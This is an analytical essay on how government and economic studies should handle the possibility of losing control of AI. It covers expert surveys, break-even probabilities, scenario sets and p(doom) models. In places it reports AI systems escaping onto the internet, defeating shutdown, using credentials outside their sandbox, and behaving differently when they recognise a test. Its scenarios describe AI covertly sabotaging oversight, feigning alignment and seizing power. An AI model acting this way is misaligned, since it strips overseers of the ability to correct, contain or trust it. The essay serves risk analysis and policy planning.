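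Another difference is that losing control of AI could wipe out the growth that an economics ministry had counted as a benefit, so leaving out that risk makes the ministry's account of the benefits wrong. Pollution from a refinery in Louisiana doesn't stop trains in Utah, so the Board could leave it out and still describe the railroad's economic benefits correctly.

The railroad case shares one weakness with many AI studies. Much of the line's economic value came from carrying oil. The Board weighed that value against environmental harms, but mostly left out the harms of producing and burning the oil. A ministry does the same if it counts the income from autonomous agents and leaves their dangers to another office. Including both or leaving out both would be more consistent.

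Even so, the Board did more than the Court thought necessary. It forecast how many wells the railroad might add, which gave other agencies a number to work with, and it consulted other agencies on the effects it did study. The law requires such consultation where appropriate. A ministry could do as much for AI with little effort. It could send its draft and its forecast of how widely companies will use autonomous agents to the institute that studies loss of control, and ask for an estimate of p that matches the draft's dates and capability levels. If the institute can't supply one, the minister should learn that before she decides.

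## What low consensus on alignment difficulty implies

A ministry that asks a safety institute how likely humans are to lose control of AI may learn that experts don't agree on a probability. Some authors take this as a reason to assume that humans stay in control and focus on their own subject, while others take it as a reason to vary that assumption across scenarios. Which approach is right depends on how wide the disagreement is, what it is about, and what the ministry has to decide.

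### Three surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. The estimate rose to 5% if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030.

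*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends.

In February, 59 people who were about to attend a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25%, according to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.

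| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050 | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid |
| US national security practitioners | AI operates outside human control | Ten years from 2026 | 33% |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

The medians differ partly because they are for different events. Only 26% of the security practitioners saw at least a 10% chance that AI would kill over ten million people before 2050, so many of them must expect that AI could escape control without killing that many. People can also read the same question differently. One safety leader wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future, and another wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

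The samples differ too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks, and they warn that their sample may overrepresent those who consider AI an important issue. The safety leaders had mostly concluded that the risk was serious before they were surveyed. Averaging the three medians would mix estimates of different events made by different groups.

Experts were no closer to agreement in 2023. That year the think tank AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reported an average estimate of a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI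 by 2100, while the skeptical group gave 0.12%.

Such figures are easy to misreport. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the security survey, says that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which turns a median probability into a share of respondents. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a similar error involving LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The researchers asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress. An author therefore can't use the LEAP figure to combine the experts' 1% and 5% into a single forecast.

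### What the experts disagree about

Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to the three conditions for a loss of control: AI's capabilities, its tendencies and its deployment. Some skeptics argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities. Others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The first of these objections is weaker than it was. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of control would probably require. By November, METR had found that some public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

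But agreement about capabilities probably wouldn't end the dispute. The skeptical group of 2023 consisted mainly of superforecasters, yet superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030. Among the safety leaders, those who expect AGI sooner tend to see more risk, but the correlation is only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The link might be stronger in a group that included people who think AGI is a century away.

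The difficulty of alignment is most closely related to the question of how AI systems will tend to behave. Bengio and colleagues find too little evidence to say whether the tendencies of today's systems will carry over to more capable ones. Surveys about outcomes don't directly measure how hard people think alignment is. An engineer who thinks it is very hard may still give a low chance of losing control because she expects governments to stop dangerous projects, while a colleague who thinks it is easy may give a high chance because he expects companies to skip the work.

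There is more agreement about smaller failures. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. They most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Not all of these would be failures of control. Still, an author whose growth model assumes twenty-five years without a serious AI accident can't defend that assumption by citing a lack of consensus.

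Experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. So a ministry that asks only one adviser for a range will probably get one that is too narrow.

### Christiano's warning and Anthropic's rating

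In November 2026, Paul Christiano and the AI company Anthropic seemed to contradict each other about the risk from AI. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems would run the world as humans do today, with nobody able to stop them. The same month, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model as low.

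Both could be right, because they were answering different questions. Anthropic rates only its own existing models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that these models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. It also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Christiano was talking about every developer and about models that nobody has built yet. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years.

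Small risks from single models can also add up. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance of disaster per model, and five developers each release four such models a year for three years. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster among the 60 models is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. At 0.1% per model, it would be about 6%. Anthropic attaches no number to "low", so a reader can't tell which rate is closer to what the company believes. In September Anthropic said it had moved from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

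Christiano's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover depend on what developers do. In Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and "significantly more" than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. His three-year estimate is near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Constantin notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano was speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's board.

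Neither statement can justify or rule out the control assumption by itself. An economist writing about 2045 can't rely on a rating of 2026 models, and she shouldn't apply Christiano's 50% to a scenario in which governments make companies slow down.

Outsiders have had little chance to check Anthropic's rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they worked only from the report itself and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

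### The argument for leaving control out

Authors who leave out the question of human control can argue that there is no defensible probability of losing it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a theory of orbits. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters' estimates are just personal judgments.

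When experts disagree this much, any probability an author picks for losing control of AI will look arbitrary, and it may overshadow the rest of her work. Suppose a finance ministry expects national income of 300 if people keep control and 100 if they lose it. If it uses the skeptics' 0.12% from 2023 as the probability of losing control, its overall forecast is 299.8. If it uses the concerned group's 20%, the forecast is 260. The ministry's economists may know a great deal about income but nothing that would help them choose between the two probabilities.

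A study can also lose readers if it rests on a contested premise. Several of the national security practitioners rejected planning around AGI or superintelligence. One didn't consider these "useful constructs to inform policy", and another wrote that the military can improve its capabilities without judging how likely such systems are. An official with these views might stop reading a study of logistics that begins with an AI takeover.

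The worry about readers seems the weakest of the three. In the same survey, 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A study that never mentions the possibility might lose more of these readers than one that does.

Economists also use very uncertain numbers when they have to. Sytsma, for example, ran his growth model for RAND across a thousandfold range of agents per unit of hardware. A 170-fold gap between two groups of forecasters is no reason to treat control differently from other uncertain inputs.

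### The argument for varying it

Scenario planners vary factors that are both important and uncertain, so wide disagreement among experts is a reason to vary controllability. Planners don't need an agreed probability to do this, because many scenario sets assign none. For example, experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, and Bengio and colleagues don't assume a single speed. They consider it plausible that progress until 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they don't say how likely each path is.

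Disagreement also doesn't make the risk small. A minister who can't tell which group from 2023 was right, and gives each an even chance, should put the risk at about 10%, the average of 20% and 0.12%. To reach an estimate of 1%, she would have to be about 96% sure that the skeptics were right. Some forecasters prefer to combine estimates with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high numbers and yields about 1.5% here. Even that is far from zero, yet a decision based only on a study that assumes control in effect treats the chance of losing it as zero.

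Disagreement about a factor justifies varying it only if the factor also matters to the decision, because there is always someone who disagrees. People argue about whether a solar storm will destroy the power grid, but a study of school meals can ignore the question.

### Control by ordinary means

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organizations learned to use them. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

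Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish how capable a system is from how much power people give it. A very capable model can do little harm if it has no access to anything important, and companies already know how to limit access. Narayanan and Kapoor list methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving a program only the permissions it needs. They also think businesses often have a commercial reason to use these methods, because a system that nobody can control is a poor product. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They don't rely much on making models themselves safe, since whether an action is harmful usually depends on its context.

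An author who accepts this doesn't need the argument from low consensus. She assumes control because she expects it, much as the director of the Congressional Budget Office assumes that the Federal Reserve will stay independent. Her assumption is then a forecast about AI, so she can't also say that control is outside the scope of her study. She should give her reasons, say roughly how confident she is, and name the evidence that would change her mind. Most economists who assume control don't make this kind of case for it.

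Some recent evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's monitoring quickly caught the agent that got onto the live internet in September 2026. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Governments can also intervene, as the US government did in June when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models already on the market. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeds its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48% of respondents said that this depends entirely on implementation, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree.

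However, 26% of respondents in the same survey thought that regaining control in this way would be difficult or impossible, and OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during the September escape. Tests of AI systems may also be getting less reliable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs of treating the situation as a test and acting on that. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. So the fall from 39% to 3.1% may reflect better engineering, a model that is better at recognizing tests, or both.

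The speed of adoption is also in dispute. Bengio and colleagues report that Americans adopted general-purpose AI faster than they adopted the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from letting an agent run a power station. Their forecast would become much less plausible if utilities and banks began giving unsupervised agents broad permissions, or if a misaligned system did serious damage that monitoring had missed. It would become more plausible if incidents grew rarer even as agents became more capable and more numerous.

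Their forecast also depends on whether people react to warnings in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists disagreed about this too. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

### Comparing the range with the break-even probability

A ministry can often make a decision without settling any of this. It first works out the break-even probability and then checks on which side of it the expert estimates fall:

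- If they all lie below it, every expert should prefer the option that is better when people keep control, so the study can assume control.
- If they all lie above it, the disagreement doesn't matter either, but a study that assumes control would recommend the wrong option.
- If they fall on both sides, the study should vary control.

The estimates have to cover the same event, period and place as the decision. The author also has to decide in advance whose estimates count, because there will always be extreme ones, such as 95%. One reasonable rule is to take the middle half of the answers from several groups, including the most worried and the most skeptical. She should be careful with surveys that aim at consensus. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes one that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback in between. This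 can improve the central estimate, but it may also narrow the spread that this test depends on.

**School tutors.** Suppose a school authority can buy AI tutors for one year at a cost of 100. They bring benefits of 200 if people keep control of AI that year and nothing if they don't. The authority breaks even when

200 × (1 − p) = 100

so the break-even probability is 50%. Buying the tutors has almost no effect on p.

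Christiano's estimates are among the most alarming for so short a period. He puts the risk near 10%, or significantly higher if nobody slows down. But even if nobody does, he sees only about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. A takeover presumably requires something close to superintelligence, so his higher estimate can hardly be much above a third. Security practitioners at the upper quartile gave 75% over ten years, which is about 13% a year if the risk is constant. Christiano's estimates and this annual figure are all below 50%, so the authority can assume control, but it should still ask what happens if the supplier has to withdraw a model. If the tutors' benefits were only 120, the break-even probability would be about 17%, and Christiano's higher estimate might exceed it.

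**Autonomous agents.** In the choice between RAND's Tool World and Agent World, by contrast, the median expert's forecasts for 2050 favor Agent World. In the earlier illustration, the break-even probability for the extra risk from agents was 18%, 11% or 7%, depending on the planner's risk aversion. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario resembles Tool World and its rapid one resembles Agent World, so the difference between the forecasts for the two scenarios suggests an extra risk of about four percentage points, which is below all three break-even levels.

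The middle half of the security practitioners' estimates starts at 15%, and their median is 33%. If most of that risk comes from autonomous agents, Tool World is better for a planner whose break-even probability is 7% or 11%, and at the median estimate it is also better for one at 18%. The safety leaders' estimates lead to the same conclusion. Because the range of estimates extends both above and below the break-even probabilities, a government shouldn't make this choice using a study that assumes AI stays under human control.

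The experts' four points leave out any loss of control that doesn't kill a tenth of humanity, while the practitioners' 33% probably includes events much milder than the total loss in the illustration. The range might narrow if a government asked both groups how much more likely people are to lose control of AI permanently by 2045 under a policy that allows autonomous agents than under one that restricts AI to tools.

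Even if everyone agreed on p, they might disagree on the break-even probability. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) point out that governments haven't agreed on how much risk from AI is tolerable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how high a chance of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too unsure to name one. Among the 56 who gave both a limit and an estimate of the risk, 45% put the risk above their own limit, 16% put it in the same range, and 39% put it below.

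A ministry should therefore compare the highest credible estimate of p with the lowest break-even probability that its own government would defend. For autonomous agents, that break-even probability might be 7% rather than 18%.

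## Letting controllability vary, and what that costs

A government deciding how much freedom to give AI agents needs to compare a future in which people keep control with one in which they don't. The Government Office for Science offers British departments both kinds in its scenarios for 2030. Other institutions have varied control in different ways, from a workshop with intelligence officials to a growth model that includes extinction. Varying control takes more work than assuming it, and most of these studies still leave out some combination of conditions that a reader may need.

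### How the British scenarios vary control

The office built its original set from five uncertainties and narrowed their 32 combinations to five scenarios. For the 2026 edition, it kept this framework but rewrote the evidence and the scenarios. It also renamed "safety" as "security" and separated labor displacement from adoption, which brought the uncertainties to six. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, where 1 and 5 mark the plausible limits for 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026.

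| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Labor displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI agents sometimes surprise their operators by deleting emails or documents, but they do little lasting damage. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. Augmented Growth is rated 5 because dangerous incidents earlier in the decade led to much better safety techniques. In Transformation Economy, systems generally do what their operators intend, though criminals still misuse them. In Take-Off, the leading system covertly sabotages work that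 might limit its autonomy, and the people in charge dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race.

### What the five scenarios leave untested

The security score combines alignment, control, interpretability (how well people can understand a system's reasoning) and malicious use, which can move in opposite directions. In Take-Off, the leading systems are hard to trick into ignoring their safeguards, but they have hidden goals of their own. In Open Frontier, developers have made progress on getting systems to act as intended, but anyone can download a model and strip out its safeguards. A department that sees only a score of 2 can't tell whether to prepare for criminals or for rogue software. Checking users' identities may stop a criminal, but it doesn't stop a model from pursuing its own goals.

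The set also has no scenario that combines the most capable AI with human control, and none in which AI matches the average person and often escapes control. Five of the six scores differ between Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If a department's plan works in one and fails in the other, its staff can't tell whether more capable AI or the loss of control caused the difference.

The earlier edition came closer to separating the two. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" described a system that might be too general for anyone to evaluate fully, and it scored 4 on safety. The office later merged it with a scenario about unpredictable AI to make "Take-Off", and lowered the score to 1. It did so because both scenarios dealt with misalignment, and merging them made room for "Augmented Growth", which gives a more balanced picture of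 risks and opportunities. But the merger removed the only case of very advanced AI with a high safety score.

A finance ministry that tested its plans only against growth in 2030 could also misread Take-Off and conclude that losing control of AI is good for tax revenue. By 2030 in that scenario, unemployment is above recession levels, but the economy is growing as fast as it did in the postwar boom. The office describes the worst harms only in a short outlook for 2040.

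A department that plans only with Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is again assuming human control, even though the full set of scenarios varies it. The choice is tempting because these are the two scenarios in which AI progress continues at roughly its current pace. But Transformation Economy isn't a clear case of human control. People override AI less and less, and the office expects people to lose influence in the 2030s even if the systems remain secure. This may be a passive loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, but the scenario still scores 4 for security.

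The Department of Health and Social Care chose better by assuming high capability and keeping Take-Off alongside the other two scenarios with advanced AI. But it reinterpreted the security question for its own field as whether governance frameworks can manage risk without making the country less competitive. An official could answer that at length without considering an AI system that disobeys. A department that adapts the scenarios should therefore check that its questions still cover human control.

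### Changing control and little else

A Canadian exercise treats controllability as an uncertainty of its own. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the design. They combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading developers, which makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, and picked five. Three of the five involve superintelligence:

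| Scenario | Who controls superintelligent AI | Main danger | Aim of international cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercompetition | Two or more rival actors | War between them | Reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One actor | Global tyranny | Make sure the AI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody | Human extinction | Prevent anyone from building it |

Since capability is the same in all three scenarios, an official can see what difference control makes. If people keep control, two serious dangers remain, and each needs a different treaty. The British set can't show this. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, at least if it arrives soon. They include a scenario that assumes it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it, and to show readers how much depends on that premise. So an author can assume control in one scenario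 and still tell readers that she doubts it.

The Canadian set has the opposite gap, since its less capable AI is always mostly controllable. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought that control was more feasible for such systems, and that controllable AI would spread further and so create more opportunities for misuse. Leaving out the uncontrolled case was a reasonable way to keep the set small in 2025. But in the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's models got past their restrictions while still far from superintelligent, so a new set would probably need a case in which less capable AI is uncontrolled.

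The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with more factors. CFG says its team listed 25, kept nine and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. One question was whether anybody knows a method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work. Safeguards against misuse were a separate question. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. It treated alignment as less critical wherever AI had not automated AI research, so its scenarios have much the same gap as the Canadian set.

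CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios with two endings each. Its two main variables are how fast AI improves and how many developers lead, but the scenario called Take-off also varies alignment. Both Take-off endings share the same history until early 2030, when AI systems run whole organizations and human leaders mostly approve what the systems recommend. In one ending, the systems continue to serve human welfare and the world economy grows by more than 10% a year. In the other, the systems had only pretended to be aligned, and they seize power in 2032.

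When endings share a history, the author writes most of the story only once, and readers can look for the last point at which somebody could still have found out which ending was coming. But people don't really keep control in either of CFG's endings. In the happy one, most of them feel that they are no longer in charge, and the AI systems sometimes put their own interests first. CFG varies whether AI is aligned, but in both endings humans have already handed over most decisions. A ministry that wants to study a world where people can still correct the systems would have to add a third ending.

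### Putting extinction into economic forecasts

Economists can vary control inside a model. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build theirs on four probabilities:

- p1: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives by a given date;
- p2: this AI takes over the important decisions, so that humans can no longer interfere;
- p3: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
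- p4: its goals are good at first, but it can't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong.

The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p1 · p2 · p3 + p1 · p2 · (1 − p3) · p4

If all four were 50%, it would be 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

In Growiec and Prettner's tree, the benefits of AI also depend on whether it takes over. They assume that the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover, and by 5% to 40% a year after a takeover by well-aligned AI. They think growth can't explode while humans still make the important decisions, because humans decide too slowly. They would therefore consider it inconsistent to assume that people keep control and also project growth of 20% a year.

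They calculate how high p3 could be before a planner acting for all of humanity would prefer to avoid the takeover. With logarithmic value, this threshold ranges from 5.5% to 91%, depending on the growth rate and the planner's patience. With a risk aversion of 2, it falls to between 1 and 13 in a million.

The tiny figures depend heavily on one scaling choice. Growiec and Prettner set the value of being alive to zero at one unit of consumption, and their results imply that people start with about 47,000 units. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, while Jones uses a multiple of six. Redoing their calculation with Jones's multiple gives a tolerable risk of about 1% to 9%. Their main conclusion, that the world should spend much more on AI safety, doesn't depend on the tiny figures, because their planner would also pay a great deal for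 safety with logarithmic value.

Economists can at least narrow the range of estimates for the value of a year of life by studying what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. Nobody has comparable data on p3, p4 or how fast an economy would grow after AI had taken it over. An economist who adds failure of control to a model therefore has to invent its most important numbers, and the results may look much more precise than those numbers justify.

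The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas dealt with this problem by hardly modeling the failure at all. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, June 2025) charts American income per person since 1870, with several paths to 2050. Its central forecast is that AI might bring growth to 2.1% a year for ten years. According to Thornhill's *Who's right about AI*, the chart also includes a path on which superintelligence causes a massive rise in income and another on which humanity dies out and income drops to zero.

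In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey objects that no model or regression lies behind either extreme line. This is a fair criticism of the benign line, because somebody had to choose how steep to make it. The extinction line needs no regression, since nobody produces anything after extinction, but officials can't test a policy against it. The chart also doesn't show a bounded loss of control. Still, the two extra lines take very little effort to add, and readers can see at a glance that the central forecast leaves some futures out.

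### What varying control costs

Each extra two-way uncertainty doubles the number of combinations. If the Government Office for Science split its security question into control and misuse, it would have seven uncertainties and 128 combinations instead of six and 64. The extra checking would be modest, because analysts can rule out most combinations by looking at pairs of outcomes, and the number of pairs would rise only from 60 to 84.

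Space in the final set of scenarios is scarcer. Officials will test a plan against five scenarios but probably not against fifteen. If the set stays at five, adding an uncertainty gives the scenarios one more way to differ and makes it harder for readers to tell which difference matters. Crossing two levels of capability with two levels of control already takes four of the five scenarios, which leaves one for everything else.

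Large exercises are also slow. CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts, some of whom couldn't take part in every round. Important news arrived too late for structured feedback. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks AI can handle would more than quadruple during such a project.

Vivid failures can draw attention away from more likely ones. Members of the public who saw the British office's earlier scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, perhaps partly because the office had deliberately left out any scenarios that were largely favorable. The Dallas chart drew a similar reaction. Its headline was about higher living standards, but Thornhill opened with extinction and Richey with the singularity. Two commentators are a small sample, but their reaction was probably predictable.

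Details make a story more memorable but less likely. If a scenario contains five developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 33% chance. CFG's loss-of-control scenario involves assassinations by bird-sized drones and ends in 2196 with 220 million people living in protected zones. Officials who spend an afternoon discussing the drones may never get to the service outages in Open Frontier, which they could prepare for. Other officials will dismiss the exercise as science fiction. A less dramatic failure that the country can recover from should reduce both problems.

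### Cheaper ways to include a failure

An author who can't afford a full set of scenarios has several cheaper options. The cheapest is an annex that lists the main conclusions and says which would change if people partly lost control. She can write one in a day or two without any new modeling. For a study of AI and employment it might look like this:

| Conclusion | If people partly lost control |
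|---|---|
| Retraining helps displaced clerks more than a wage subsidy does | Probably still true |
| Tax revenue will grow enough to pay for income support | Doubtful, because firms may cut back on AI |
| The government should speed up adoption | May reverse, because faster adoption gives AI systems more access |

The annex is enough if the conclusions that matter to the reader's decision still hold when controllability varies. It would be enough for a labor ministry choosing between retraining and the subsidy. A ministry considering faster adoption would also need to know how large or how likely a failure would have to be before the advice changed.

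A sensitivity test can answer that if the failure is partial and works through quantities already in the study. Suppose a tax office could replace most of its clerks with AI agents and save 200 over ten years, or keep enough clerks to take over in an emergency and save 140. If the supplier had to withdraw its models for several months, the office would lose 90 under the first plan and 10 under the second. After one withdrawal, the first plan would have saved 110 and the second 130. The first plan is better only if the office expects fewer than 0.75 withdrawals (60/80) in a decade. A British office that relied on either of the two Anthropic models that the US government closed to foreigners in June 2026 would already have had one withdrawal, though perhaps a shorter one.

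Analysts can also estimate how often partial failures happen and how long they last, because companies and newspapers report pauses, outages and withdrawn models. A team without a formal model can still test its plan against one of the "shocks" that the British office suggests. In this shock, the checks and guardrails agreed between governments and leading AI companies don't work, perhaps because nobody can test a general system in every use. Applying this shock to Augmented Growth brings back the failure that a department leaves out when it plans only with the controlled scenarios.

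A sensitivity test doesn't help much when a failure would change who makes decisions or which options remain. An electricity regulator can't represent rogue agents inside the grid by raising its assumed cost of AI by 20%. It needs at least one failure scenario, which takes more work because somebody has to think through how companies, the public and other governments would respond.

That scenario should keep the AI capability of the study's main scenario but change the level of human control and whatever depends on it. A regulator that plans with Transformation Economy could lower the security score from 4 to 2 and add the rogue systems and outages from Open Frontier. Adoption could plausibly stay high if the failures began after companies had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. The damage should be serious but recoverable, so that the regulator has something to decide, such as how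 many human operators to keep on call.

One failure scenario is enough to test whether a plan would still work if people lost control of AI. To choose between policies that change the chance of losing control, a government also needs an estimate of that chance under each policy. A set of scenarios shared by every department needs more than one failure scenario, since its authors can't know which decisions will depend on control. The British set of five already has two scenarios in which control fails, but it would be more useful with a sixth, in which AI is as capable as in Take-Off and people can still correct it.

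## Stating the condition so that readers keep it

An author who assumes human control rather than varying it still has to make sure readers know that she has done so. Many of them will see her main number in a news report or social media post, without an explanation of what it depends on. In early 2026, an essay about inherited wealth set off an argument over whether one sentence about such an assumption is enough.

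### Who would inherit an automated economy

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As long as production needs workers, an extra hammer is worth little when there are too few people to use it. So when the rich accumulate capital, they push its returns down and wages up, which limits inequality. Once machines can replace all human labor, that limit disappears and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

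Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They suggest that the figure for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Because the rich will probably continue saving more and earning higher returns, they expect inequality to keep rising unless governments coordinate a steep tax on capital.

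They limit their claims by making no prediction about when AGI will arrive and by naming several conditions: no strong redistribution, no large wars or other shocks that break up fortunes, and no unprecedented generosity among the rich. Human control of the machines isn't on the list, but their vocabulary depends on it. They say income goes to "robot-owners" and describe the entrepreneurs of the future as "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", but owners whose robots didn't obey them would have little to pass on.

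Readers who saw only the summaries got something closer to a forecast. According to the subtitle, Piketty is "probably right about the future". When Patel shared the essay, he wrote that full automation "will probably lead to ever-increasing inequality", with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies. Trammell and Patel added notes or corrected figures on four days in January 2026. One note defines "full automation", but none mentions whether people control AI.

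### What Mowshowitz doubts

Besides human control, Mowshowitz finds unstated premises that the universe will keep supporting humanity and that private property will remain secure at any scale, up to whole galaxies. To make sense of the tax proposals, he adds a human government that can collect taxes and perhaps some democratic control over it, which brings his list to ten.

He would doubt the scenario even if engineers solved alignment in every sense. The best returns will go to AI systems that somebody has told, directly or indirectly, to seek them. If the law lets those systems own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital. If the law forbids them to own it, they will find it hard to trade, and property rights may stop working well. He also thinks AI systems might eventually agree to take human property while respecting each other's. People have often done the same to groups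 that were rich but otherwise powerless.

The choice between AI owners and a broken market seems less stark than Kulveit makes it. A fund manager trades with her clients' money, and an AI system could do the same. One commenter on his essay expects property to become more secure, citing Harold Demsetz's theory that property rights emerge where their benefits exceed the cost of enforcing them. If AI lowers the cost of monitoring, enforcement should increase. But that helps human owners only if they control the monitoring systems, so this argument also assumes that AI stays under human control.

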